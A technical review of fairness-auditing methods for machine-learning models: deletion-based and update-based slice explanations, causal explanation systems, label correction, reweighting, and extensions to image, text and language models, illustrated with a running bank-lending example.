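Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible predictor, because the available features don't determine the outcome. Bias is the error that a type of model makes on average because it can't represent the true pattern, and doesn't refer to prejudice here. Variance is the error that comes from the particular limited sample the model learned from. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts.

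Each part has a different remedy. If younger people's credit histories are too short to predict repayment well, the bank needs more informative features. If a simple model fits older people better than younger people, a more flexible one may help. If the model is unreliable for younger people because its training data includes so few of them, the bank needs more records. Chen and colleagues estimate the value of more data by training on samples of increasing size and extrapolating.

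To see what deletion does when variance is the problem, suppose a bank predicts how many weeks late borrowers will pay by taking the average for their age group. If individual results in each group have a variance of 1, the average of n records has a variance of 1/n. The variance is 0.0025 for 400 older borrowers and 0.02 for 50 younger borrowers, so the difference in error is 0.0175.

| Change to the data | Error from variance, older | Error from variance, younger | Difference |
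|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.0200 | 0.0175 |
| Delete 67 older borrowers (15% of the data) | 0.0030 | 0.0200 | 0.0170 |
| Delete 350 older borrowers | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Add 350 younger borrowers | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

No deletion within FUME's usual limit of 15% reduces the difference much here. A large enough deletion can remove it, but only by making predictions for older people as bad as those for younger people. An auditor who finds no slice with a large R should therefore consider whether the problem is a lack of data.

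This approach explains only differences in error, such as those measured by equal opportunity and equalized odds. A perfectly accurate classifier can still have a gap on statistical parity, the measure used for most of the published slices.

### Are slices just places to look?

Defenders of these systems can reply that slices are only suggestions about where to look. Pradhan and colleagues describe their German Credit slices as parts of the data that "may have potential errors and hence, need attention". In Surve and Pradhan's story, Anne wants to inspect the records for mistakes before she acts on them. Nobody has to delete a slice or accuse anyone of mislabelling it just because its R is high.

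This is a reasonable defence, and it makes many of the causal objections less serious. If a slice contains no errors, Anne has lost an afternoon. But the defence only works if slices with a high R are more likely to contain problems than other records are, and the bank example shows that this isn't guaranteed. Pradhan and colleagues tested error detection with their poisoned records, but in that test they ranked clusters of similar records, not slices with a description. Most of the older people in their top German Credit slices have good labels, which explains why deleting the slices reduces the gap but doesn't show that any of the labels are wrong.

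Surve and Pradhan claim more than this defence allows. They write that their comparisons of label shares and feature importance provide "good enough evidences" that a slice really induces bias, and that these comparisons help validate the algorithm. But older people have more favourable labels in German Credit as a whole, so they would also have the larger share in about three quarters of random sets of 40 borrowers. Feature importance can also change simply because the forest has trained on different data.

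A better test would be to give reviewers several slices with a high R, mixed with slices of similar size whose R is close to zero. The reviewers shouldn't know which are which, because people who expect to find a problem in 40 records can usually find something odd. The reviewers would check the records against original documents and count the errors. If the two kinds of slice had similar error rates, R would be a poor guide to where to look.

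### Adding a causal model

Some newer systems try to go beyond deletion by using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph for Anne's bank might have arrows from age to savings and from savings to repayment. The data alone usually can't determine all the arrows, so someone who knows the subject has to supply some of them.

*CausalExplain* (Ashkari and Rezig, 2025) demonstrates a system that uses causal graphs to trace a model's predictions to slices of its training data. The system is designed to work with any type of model and, like Gopher, returns a ranked list of descriptions. It explains predictions rather than a fairness gap. Its causal claims depend on the graph, so an arrow in the wrong direction or a missing common cause could lead it to the wrong slice.

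*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExDis, which explains a difference between two groups in the data rather than a model. It looks for slices where the difference is large or reversed. For each slice, it looks for a "treatment", a changeable condition that affects the two groups differently. In a survey of software developers, for example, data and business analysts earned $106,000 on average and back-end developers $96,000. ExDis reports that among white people aged 25 to 34, having six to eight years of professional coding experience raises pay by $44,058 for analysts but only $10,552 for back-end developers.

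To calculate these figures, ExDis estimates the conditional average treatment effect (CATE). For a treatment T, an outcome O and a slice S, this is

CATE = E[O | do(T = 1), S] − E[O | do(T = 0), S]

where do(T = 1) means giving everyone in the slice the treatment, and do(T = 0) means giving it to nobody. ExDis calculates the CATE separately for the two groups and scores the explanation by the absolute difference, divided by the largest outcome in the data.

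Nobody actually gave people coding experience at random, so Blau and colleagues have to make several assumptions:

- The causal graph is correct, and the data include every common cause of the treatment and the outcome that needs adjusting for.
- People with the same values of those common causes include some who had the treatment and some who did not.
- One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.
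- An expert has correctly divided the features into those that can change, such as experience, and those that can't, such as ethnicity.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Blau and colleagues state part of it as the treatment and the outcome being independent after adjustment for their common causes. Youngmann, Cafarella and colleagues (2024) give the same condition in *Summarized Causal Explanations For Aggregate Views*. Taken literally, it would mean that no treatment has any effect. The correct condition is that, after adjustment, the treatment is independent of the outcomes that people would have with and without it.

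ExDis uses the search for treatments from CauSumX, which Youngmann and colleagues introduced to explain differences in averages, such as average salaries in different countries. According to CauSumX, being white and under 45 raises pay by $29,000 in countries with high inequality. But a policymaker can't change anyone's race or age, so under the last assumption ExDis allows such features only in the description of a slice.

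Even so, some of its findings are hard to believe. Among white heterosexual people whose parents attended secondary school, hoping to become a manager within five years supposedly raises analysts' pay by $154,024, which is more than their average pay of $129,749. It seems more likely that a few very high salaries distorted the estimate, or that well-paid people are more likely to expect a promotion. If pay affects ambition, the treatment is partly a result of the outcome.

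Blau and colleagues also replaced their causal graphs with three alternatives. The total score of the explanations ranged from zero to about 2.5 times the original score, depending on the graph and the dataset. They note that the selected explanations were largely similar and call ExDis robust. That conclusion seems too strong, because the score fell to zero with some graphs.

Blau and colleagues compare ExDis with a version of FairDebugger, which found no valid explanations on two of their three datasets. On the third, it achieved 26% of the score of an exhaustive search, against 84% for ExDis. This is weak evidence of how well FairDebugger does its usual task, because they had to replace the change in a forest's fairness gap with the change in their own score, and they fixed one treatment in advance. They acknowledge that this treatment may not have been the best one for each slice.

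| | Deletion and retraining | CausalExplain | ExDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | A model's fairness gap | A model's predictions | A difference between groups in the data |
| What it names | A training slice | A training slice | A slice and a treatment |
| Does it need a causal graph? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main risk | Mistaking useful deletions for errors | A wrong graph | A wrong graph or a missing common cause |

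Deletion needs fewer assumptions because the auditor makes the change and observes the result. ExDis estimates the results of changes that nobody made, but it can address why the groups have different outcomes, which deletion can't. Before training a model, Anne could use ExDis to study why younger borrowers repay less often. It would not explain why her forest's gap is larger or smaller than the difference in the labels.

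## What can be done with a slice other than deleting it?

Deleting the 40 or so borrowers in Gopher's top slice also removes any accurate information the model could have learned from them. Zhu and colleagues note that an auditor may prefer to change the training data as little as possible, so Gopher can edit the records in a slice instead of deleting them. It looks for a single change to the features that shrinks the fairness gap and makes that change to every record in the slice. Pradhan and colleagues call the result an update-based explanation.

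### How Gopher finds an update

The change δ is a list with one number per feature, and each record z in the slice S becomes z + δ. If δ's entry for weekly working hours is 8, a person recorded as working 32 hours is now recorded as working 40. δ has no entry for the label, so a person labelled a good risk keeps that label.

To estimate the effect, Gopher takes one step of gradient descent from the trained parameters θ\*, using the edited data. The gradients of the original records add up to zero at θ\*, so the step simplifies to

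Δθ = (η/n) Σ [∇ℓ(z, θ\*) − ∇ℓ(z + δ, θ\*)], summed over z in S

The first term in the bracket is the effect of deleting a record, and the second is the effect of adding its edited version. The estimated change in the gap is ∇F(θ\*)ᵀΔθ. Only the second term depends on δ, so when F is the privileged group's rate minus the protected group's, the best update has the highest value of

J(δ) = ∇F(θ\*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z + δ, θ\*), summed over z in S

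Gopher finds it by repeatedly moving δ in the direction that improves J fastest:

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + α ∇J(δₖ)

where α is the size of each move. (Pradhan and colleagues print a minus sign here. That is correct if F is the protected group's rate minus the privileged group's, which is the order that Zhu and colleagues use. With the order in the original paper, it would widen the gap.)

These moves treat every feature as a continuous number, so an edited record could end up with a gender code of 0.7 or a working week of −5 hours. Gopher replaces each such record with the nearest permitted one:

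z′ = the permitted record with the smallest distance ‖z′ − (z + δ)‖

This combination of gradient steps and corrections is called projected gradient descent. The corrections only ensure that each feature has a valid value, so they don't rule out odd combinations, such as a man whose family relationship is "wife".

Editing took between 0.22 and 0.5 seconds per record. At 0.24 seconds, the rate for the census data, a slice of 3,000 people would take 12 minutes, so it makes sense that Pradhan and colleagues generated updates only for the top slices.

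### Updates compared with deletions

| Dataset | Slice | Gap removed by deletion | Gap removed by update |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Age at least 45, female | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| | Age at least 45, male, all credits paid back duly | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| | No other debtors, employed 1 to 4 years, two more conditions | 14.8% | 5.4% |
| Census income | Divorced, separated or widowed, age at least 45 | 13.3% | 13.8% |
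| | Female, never married, not a husband or wife | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| | Female, bachelor's degree, husband or wife | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Police stops | Black, no match to a description, outdoors, under 25 | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| | Black, no match to a description, outdoors, aged 25 to 45 | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| | White, casing a victim, no violent crime, not near a crime scene | 8.2% | 13.7% |

The published tables print an arrow after each update figure. The arrow compares the update with the deletion, and points up when the update removed more of the gap. If an upward arrow meant that the gap grew, the first census update would have widened it by 13.8%, but the text reports that this update reduced the gap by at least as much as deletion. All nine arrows fit the comparison with deletion, as does the demonstration by Zhu and colleagues, where an update shrank the gap by about 42%.

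The text on the census data adds to the confusion by discussing "explanation 2" twice. The first passage describes a failed attempt to change gender and marital status, which fits the slice of never-married women. The second describes a successful change to education, which fits the third slice.

The two Gopher papers also disagree about the main German Credit example. Pradhan and colleagues change the records of women aged 45 and over to men under 45, while Zhu and colleagues change those of women under 45 to men aged 45 and over. Both report a 42% reduction, so they are probably describing the same experiment, with the ages reversed in one paper.

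Updates beat deletion in only three of the nine cases, and updates that moved people into the other group did worse than deletion on all three datasets. These results are surprising because moving people can reduce the gap in approval rates more than deleting them does. Suppose a bank has 200 older borrowers, of whom 160 are good risks, and 200 younger ones, of whom 120 are. If the classifier approves each group at its labelled rate, the gap is 80% − 60% = 20 points. Deleting 40 older good risks reduces it to 15 points. Recording those 40 people as younger reduces it to 8.3 points, because the younger group also gains good risks.

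Real classifiers use many features, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide. But the one-step estimate may also have led Gopher to poor updates. Pradhan and colleagues measured the effects of the deletions by retraining, but they don't state whether they did the same for the updates.

### An update that corrects nothing

The main objection to these updates is that they make the data less accurate. In the bank example, every label was right before the update. Afterward, the gap is 58% smaller, but the data contain 40 people who don't exist. In German Credit, nobody suspects that the bank recorded older women as younger men, so the update isn't correcting a suspected error.

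One of Gopher's updates to the police data is more troubling. Officers frisked Black people who matched no suspect's description, and the update changes the race in those people's records to white and marks them as matching a description. A model trained on the edited data may treat the two groups more equally, but the edit erases the evidence of what the officers did. Pradhan and colleagues describe updates as a way to "repair" the bias, but that word is misleading here.

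An update can still be useful as an experiment. The first census update changes only marital status, from divorced, separated or widowed to married. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 7% of unmarried people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, compared with 45% of married people. The update therefore adds many low earners to the married group, which weakens the link between marriage and high income. This narrows the gap between men and women, so the link probably contributes to that gap. Household income would distort the same link, so the update points Anne to the right column, although the records it edits are not the faulty ones.

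The first German Credit update is less informative because it changes age and gender together. Anne could change one feature at a time, retrain after each change, and compare the results with random edits to the same number of records. She should then discard the edited data.

### Which response fits which problem?

Anne can't tell from a high R what, if anything, is wrong with a slice. Ceccon and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. Anne needs outside information, such as original loan documents, before choosing a response.

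If the labels are wrong, she should correct them. In the earlier bank example, clerks marked 30 good younger borrowers as bad risks. Deleting the slice that contained them left a gap of 4.4 points. Correcting the 30 labels gives both groups 140 good risks out of 200, so the gap disappears and the bank keeps all its records.

Ceccon and colleagues show that wrong labels can make a model less fair. When they relabelled 20% of the high-earning women in the census training data as low earners, the equal opportunity gap of a logistic regression rose from 0.08 to 0.21. They measured this on test data with the original labels. If the test labels had contained the same errors, an auditor could easily have missed the problem.

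Training methods designed to improve fairness may not make a model fairer when the data is badly labelled. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports an experiment on face photographs with heavily biased labels. Ordinary training gave a statistical parity gap of 25.2 points and 77% accuracy. FairBatch, a training method designed to improve fairness, gave a gap of 25.4 points and 72% accuracy.

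Checking every label may be too expensive. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) describes an audit that changes training labels to see whether label bias could have affected the prediction for a particular person. The audit can show where a label error would matter, but not which labels are wrong.

Sometimes the labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Replacing household income with personal income would address the flaw in the census data directly. In medicine, how much care people use depends partly on their access to it, so a model that predicts use may underestimate the needs of people who can't get treatment. A model of police stops could predict whether a frisk finds a weapon instead of whether an officer decides to frisk, although that outcome is known only for people officers frisked. Ceccon and colleagues recommend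 trying several target variables.

Ceccon and colleagues found that collecting more records from a small disadvantaged group often makes little difference to the gap. They removed 80% of the disadvantaged group's training records from each of seven datasets, and the equal opportunity gap barely changed in most of them. Removing every woman from the census training data did raise the gap, from 0.08 to 0.21. When they also mislabelled 20% of the disadvantaged group's favourable cases, leaving the group out of training altogether gave a similar or smaller gap in most datasets. Anne should therefore check the labels before collecting more of the same data. Ceccon and colleagues suggest using scarce new records for testing, which would make her measurement of the gap less noisy.

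If past discrimination affected the labels but nobody can identify the individual errors, reweighting may help. The standard method gives each record the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In German Credit, about 70% of all borrowers are good risks, but only 64% of younger borrowers are. A younger good risk gets a weight of 0.70/0.64 = 1.09, and a younger bad risk gets 0.30/0.36 = 0.83. An older good risk gets 0.95, and an older bad risk gets 1.15. With these weights, both groups have 70% good risks. Deleting a slice is the same as giving its records a weight of zero.

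Reweighting can do harm when the labels are accurate. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,000 datasets in which a minority group really had a higher rate of a medical condition, 13.5% against 10%. Reweighting made the share of cases missed more equal between the groups, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. The minority's miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it would not have revealed the harm.

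### When the data are accurate

If Anne finds that the records are correct but still wants a smaller gap, she can leave the data alone and constrain the model. For example, she can give each group its own approval threshold, which doesn't require retraining. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested this on eight prediction tasks. Separate thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap had been below 0.05. The five failures with large gaps all became reductions when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on held-out data. A lender would also have to check whether the law allows different thresholds for different groups.

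A fairness constraint can narrow the gap between groups by making both worse off. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) simulates a classifier that learns from a stream of cases. Without a constraint, the classifier approved 72% of one group and 34% of the other. A statistical parity constraint lowered these rates to 33% and 29%.

Constraining the model can also make later investigation harder. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that most efficient unlearning methods don't work with popular fairness interventions, and proposes one that does. If Anne constrains her forest, she can't assume that FUME's estimates will still apply.

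### What do targeted changes cost in accuracy?

Recent experiments suggest that small, targeted changes to the data can reduce accuracy less than standard methods do. In *IFFair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to find training records that help the model with the privileged group but hurt it with the protected group. They reduce the weights of those records, to zero if necessary, while limiting the estimated loss of accuracy. The table shows their results for a neural network. The standard method here is a simple form of reweighting, which weights each record in inverse proportion to how common its combination of group and label is. COMPAS is a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

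| Dataset | Unchanged data: gap, accuracy | Standard reweighting: gap, accuracy | IFFair: gap, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 13.5 points, 76.0% | 25.3 points, 76.0% | 4.0 points, 79.0% |
| Census income | 19.3 points, 84.2% | 20.2 points, 80.3% | 17.3 points, 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 16.0 points, 62.0% | 3.7 points, 59.2% | 8.4 points, 61.7% |
| Medical care | 11.6 points, 85.2% | 8.7 points, 78.5% | 7.1 points, 85.2% |

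IFFair loses almost no accuracy, but it barely narrows the gap on the census data, and on COMPAS standard reweighting narrows the gap much more than IFFair does. The tables don't show how much the results vary between runs, which matters most for German Credit.

*FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) edits feature values, as Gopher does, but chooses the edits separately for each record. It pairs each person with a similar person from the other group who has the same label. It then uses Shapley values to find the features that make the prediction most sensitive to group membership, and copies those features' values from the other person. On the census data, changing 0.12% of the training data reduced the statistical parity gap between men and women from 18.1 to 15.6 points and accuracy from 87.2% to 86.9%. A similar number of random edits resulted in a gap of 18.4 points. But like Gopher's updates,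 FairSHAP's edits replace true values with false ones.

For comparison, deleting FUME's slices reduced accuracy by at most 4%. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that roughly halving the statistical parity gap on German Credit or the census data reduced accuracy by about 2%. These figures come from different models and group definitions, so they can't show which method is best. Neither the IFFair comparison nor the FairSHAP one included Gopher or FUME, so it is unclear how much accuracy an auditor loses by changing a slice with a short description instead of scattered records.

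The measured effect of a fairness method on accuracy can also be misleading. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) show in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* that a method can appear to improve accuracy only because the original training data had the wrong proportions of each group. They recommend correcting the proportions first and then measuring how much accuracy is lost by making the model fairer. They usually recommend only a partial correction, because a full one is noisier on limited data.

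Wrong or imprecise labels cause a similar problem, because a model that stops reproducing them will appear less accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that fairness constraints on COMPAS don't reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. If Anne's bank has mislabelled good younger borrowers, a model that correctly approves them will lose accuracy on the bank's test data until someone corrects the test labels too.

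## Does the approach extend to images, text and large models?

Suppose Anne's bank starts judging applicants by the letters they write. Its training file now holds text, with no columns for age or savings, so Gopher and FUME have nothing to build a condition from. The new model is probably also a deep network (a neural network with many layers), which makes the effect of deleting records harder to estimate. Researchers have made progress on both problems, but mostly on one at a time.

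### Descriptions without columns

People can supply the missing columns by annotating the data. CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, has 40 annotated attributes, such as gray hair and eyeglasses. Jain and colleagues deleted slices of their face data that each combined a label with one of these annotations. "Young, with gray hair" is therefore a conjunction that anyone can apply to a new photograph.

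The description doesn't always fit the photographs in the slice, though. Jain and colleagues noticed, for example, that annotators had marked some people with platinum blond hair as gray-haired. As with the miscoded German Credit data, deleting the slice can work even though its description is partly false. Annotations also cover only the attributes somebody thought to record.

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, use annotations to estimate how a fairness gap would change if a training record had a different value of some "concept". In their CelebA experiment, a network predicts whether a person is attractive, the groups are men and women, and the concept is youth. A second network turns a photograph of a young person into one of an older person, or the reverse. The first network then labels the new photograph, and an influence function estimates the effect of replacing the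 original photograph with it.

The generated photographs differed too little from the originals to improve fairness much, so Yao and Liu replaced each one with a similar real photograph from the other age group. But two real people differ in much more than age, so a change in the gap doesn't isolate the effect of youth. A person can apply the concept to a new photograph, but the method scores individual photographs and doesn't return a slice.

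A program can also predict the missing columns. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. The program detects mentions of demographic groups, then classifies how favourably the text describes each group. An auditor could combine these results into a condition such as "mentions women unfavourably". A reader could apply that condition to a new page, but the slice would contain the pages the classifiers flagged, including any they flagged by mistake.

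### Finding a cluster first and naming it afterwards

If photographs have no annotations, a program can group them into clusters by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. It can also assign a new photograph to a cluster, but a person would need a description of the cluster to do so.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, add one automatically. Their system uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and phrases in the same space, so that a picture lies close to words that describe it. It looks for clusters of photographs that resemble each other and on which the classifier makes the same kind of mistake. It then picks the phrase whose embedding t gives the highest value of

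tᵀ(s − c)

where s is the average embedding of the cluster and c is the average for the most common class in it. Subtracting c keeps the system from simply naming the class. If a classifier predicts birds in photographs of empty sky, for example, the phrase should mention the sky.

To test the system, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew the slice where the model did badly. They planted three kinds of flaw. For natural images, they checked how often the system found the slice's correct name or a synonym.

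| Planted flaw | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a subclass | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| A misleading correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels in a subclass | 39.0% | 48.7% |

So the first phrase was wrong in about 60% of cases, even though every planted slice had a simple name. The clusters were imprecise too. For natural images with simulated classifiers, an average of only 5.7 of the ten photographs that best fitted the cluster belonged to the true slice, compared with 7.7 for chest X-rays. Misleading correlations are probably the closest of the three to the problems in this report's face data. For these, sorting photographs by true and predicted class found the slices better than the new clustering method did.

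This test is still more demanding than any FUME has had, because the researchers knew the right answers. But the slices are of test data, and nobody deleted any training data to see whether the model improved.

Later systems use language models to write the descriptions. In *VISLIX* (2025), one model explains individual errors and another summarises them, and users can edit the result. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts with the description instead. A language model proposes a possible weakness, a second model that handles both images and text finds matching examples, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common there. This is closer to Gopher, where the description determines which records belong to the slice, but GH-ESD's accuracy depends on how well the second model recognises what the description refers to.

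### Which photographs make a deep network unfair?

Jain and colleagues estimate the effect of training photographs with TRAK, a method that treats a deep network roughly like a logistic regression. For each photograph, it takes the gradient of the network's output with respect to all of the parameters and compresses it into a much shorter list of numbers, g. The estimated effect of training photograph i on the network's performance on photograph z is

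τᵢ(z) = g(z)ᵀ (Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ)⁻¹ gᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the network's confidence in the correct label of photograph i. The matrix in the middle plays the part of the Hessian but is small enough to invert. (Jain and colleagues print the confidence for z instead of i, which is probably a misprint, because it would scale every training photograph's score equally.) They average the results over 100 networks, each trained on half the data.

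Next, they average these effects over the validation photographs in each group G and combine the groups:

Aᵢ = Σ e^ℓ(G) τᵢ(G) / Σ e^ℓ(G), summed over the groups

Here ℓ(G) is the network's average loss on the group, so groups with higher loss count for more. The method deletes every training photograph with a negative A and retrains the network. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group. In the last column, the method had no group labels and inferred the groups from the pattern of effects.

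| Task | Before | Known groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old faces | 56.7% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Land birds or water birds | 57.9% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 67.2% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

This measure can't improve just because the better-off group does worse, as a fairness gap can. The last task shows that the method also works on text, although its groups are sentences with and without words such as "not", rather than groups of people.

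The face data also give a rough idea of how much improvement is lost when the deleted slices must be describable. Free deletion improved accuracy on the worst group by 18.9 points, while deleting the five described slices improved it by 11.7 points, or 62% as much. The comparison is inexact because Jain and colleagues don't report how many photographs the five slices contained.

Descriptions may also help with the repair. Jain and colleagues examined four classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they described in words how the photographs with the most extreme patterns of effects differed. They then sorted the validation photographs by that description and compared the resulting repair with one based on groups found automatically.

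| Class and described difference | Before | Automatic groups | Groups sorted by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf, by coat colour | 22.6% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| Tench (a fish), with or without a person | 78.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Cauliflower, cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Strawberry, on a plate or not | 35.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% |

The described groups did better in every class, though only slightly in two of them. But they had an advantage because the researchers used the same descriptions to define the worst group in the test data. Each class had only 50 test photographs, so the small differences mean little.

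### Unlearning instead of retraining

In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) try to correct a trained vision model by making it forget biased photographs. They report that statistical parity improved by up to 97% between men and women in a smile detector, and by up to 95% in a bird classifier that relied on how far away the bird was. The improvement was at most 30% for a classifier with an artificial red patch on half of its bird photographs.

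These methods don't find the responsible data; Aylapuram and colleagues chose in advance what the model should forget, such as all photographs of distant birds. Some of the methods are also poor substitutes for the removal test. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the forgotten photographs, but a model that had never learned from them might still classify many of them correctly. Another method trains the model to imitate a "teacher" on the remaining data. The teacher is a model retrained without the forgotten photographs, so Anne would already have the result she wanted to estimate.

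### Tracing social bias in language models

Text does have one kind of ready-made condition, because a program can check whether a document contains a word. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) used such conditions to study gender bias in two OLMo 2 models, with one and seven billion parameters. The models' training data are public, as are copies of the models saved at different stages of training.

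The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. They selected professions for which the model answered correctly only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. In the next stretch of training data, they changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned those professions. They then repeated that stretch of training.

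The bias fell in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. This is good evidence that the pronouns in those documents contribute to the bias, but Nadkarni and colleagues note that their methods of choosing documents don't fully explain the models' biases. They repeated only 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, both early in training, so the effect on a finished model could differ. The condition is also loose, because the pronoun and the profession only have to occur in the same document, and "she" may refer to somebody else.

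Results varied even when the researchers repeated the same training on the same data in the same order. They attribute this variation to splitting the work across processors. They ran each version of the gender experiment three times.

Their experiments on factual knowledge suggest that keywords can be better than embeddings for finding influential text. They replaced the documents that best matched a set of science questions and retrained. The smaller model's accuracy on those questions fell from 90% to 48% when the documents were matched by keyword, but only to 59% when they were matched by embedding. Keywords also had the larger effect on average in the other five comparisons, though their advantage may not hold for social bias.

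Influence estimates could find documents that neither method would. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three such estimates by retraining small language models on controlled selections of data. Examples with high estimated influence were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. Anne therefore couldn't assume that the documents with the highest estimates would show her what was wrong.

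The choice of test examples matters as well. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks for biased judgments in the human feedback that developers use to tune language models. Its influence estimates worked better when the validation examples isolated one bias, such as a preference for long answers. With less carefully chosen examples, the estimates may have reflected length instead of quality.

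*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) presents a method better suited to a slice search, because it can score groups of text of any size. The method trains one copy of the model towards a given output and another away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on the training text. The scores agreed well with retraining from scratch, but the experiments covered facts and style, not gaps between social groups.

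The data responsible for a bias may also be widely scattered. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied 1,590 questions on which a version of Olmo 3 kept choosing the same answer. Asked for a random popular butterfly, for example, it always chose the monarch. For only a small fraction of these answers did they find a matching example in the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of conversations used after the main training. They think most of the answers come from patterns spread across many examples. These preferences are between harmless options, but if social bias is equally scattered, a list of the most influential documents won't explain much of it. A slice could still work, since it can contain millions of documents, but only if they share a describable feature.

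Searching the fine-tuning data alone could also miss the source of a language model's unfairness. When Vo and colleagues reworded their questions, the answers that persisted most matched the model's preference before fine-tuning 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent. Across four models, only about a quarter of the repeated answers persisted at all after rewording. Anne should therefore measure a language model's fairness gap with many versions of each question before she looks for its cause, because the gap may only reflect how a question was worded.

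### What carries over from tables?

The removal test carries over best because it works the same way whether the deleted records are rows, photographs or web pages. But it requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model. Vo and colleagues could trace answers in Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, but outsiders can't remove a slice of those models' training data and retrain them.

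The search carries over in a simpler form. Once every record has a score, a program can add up the scores for any describable slice and retrain only for the most promising slices. This saves little computation when there are few slices. The 100 half-size training runs behind the face scores used about as much data as 50 full runs, while 40 attributes and two labels give only about 80 slices with one attribute each. Retraining once for each slice would have taken little more computation. With two attributes per slice, there would be about 1,500 slices, and the scores would save a lot of work. But adding up the scores ignores interactions between records, as it does for tables.

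The description is the weakest part. Conditions on annotations or words work much as they do in a table, but a phrase attached to a cluster is only a guess about what its members share. Deleting the cluster and retraining measures the cluster's effect but doesn't test that guess. Anne could test it by instead deleting all the training records that match the phrase and retraining. If the gap shrinks about as much per record deleted as it did for the cluster, she has some reason to trust the phrase.
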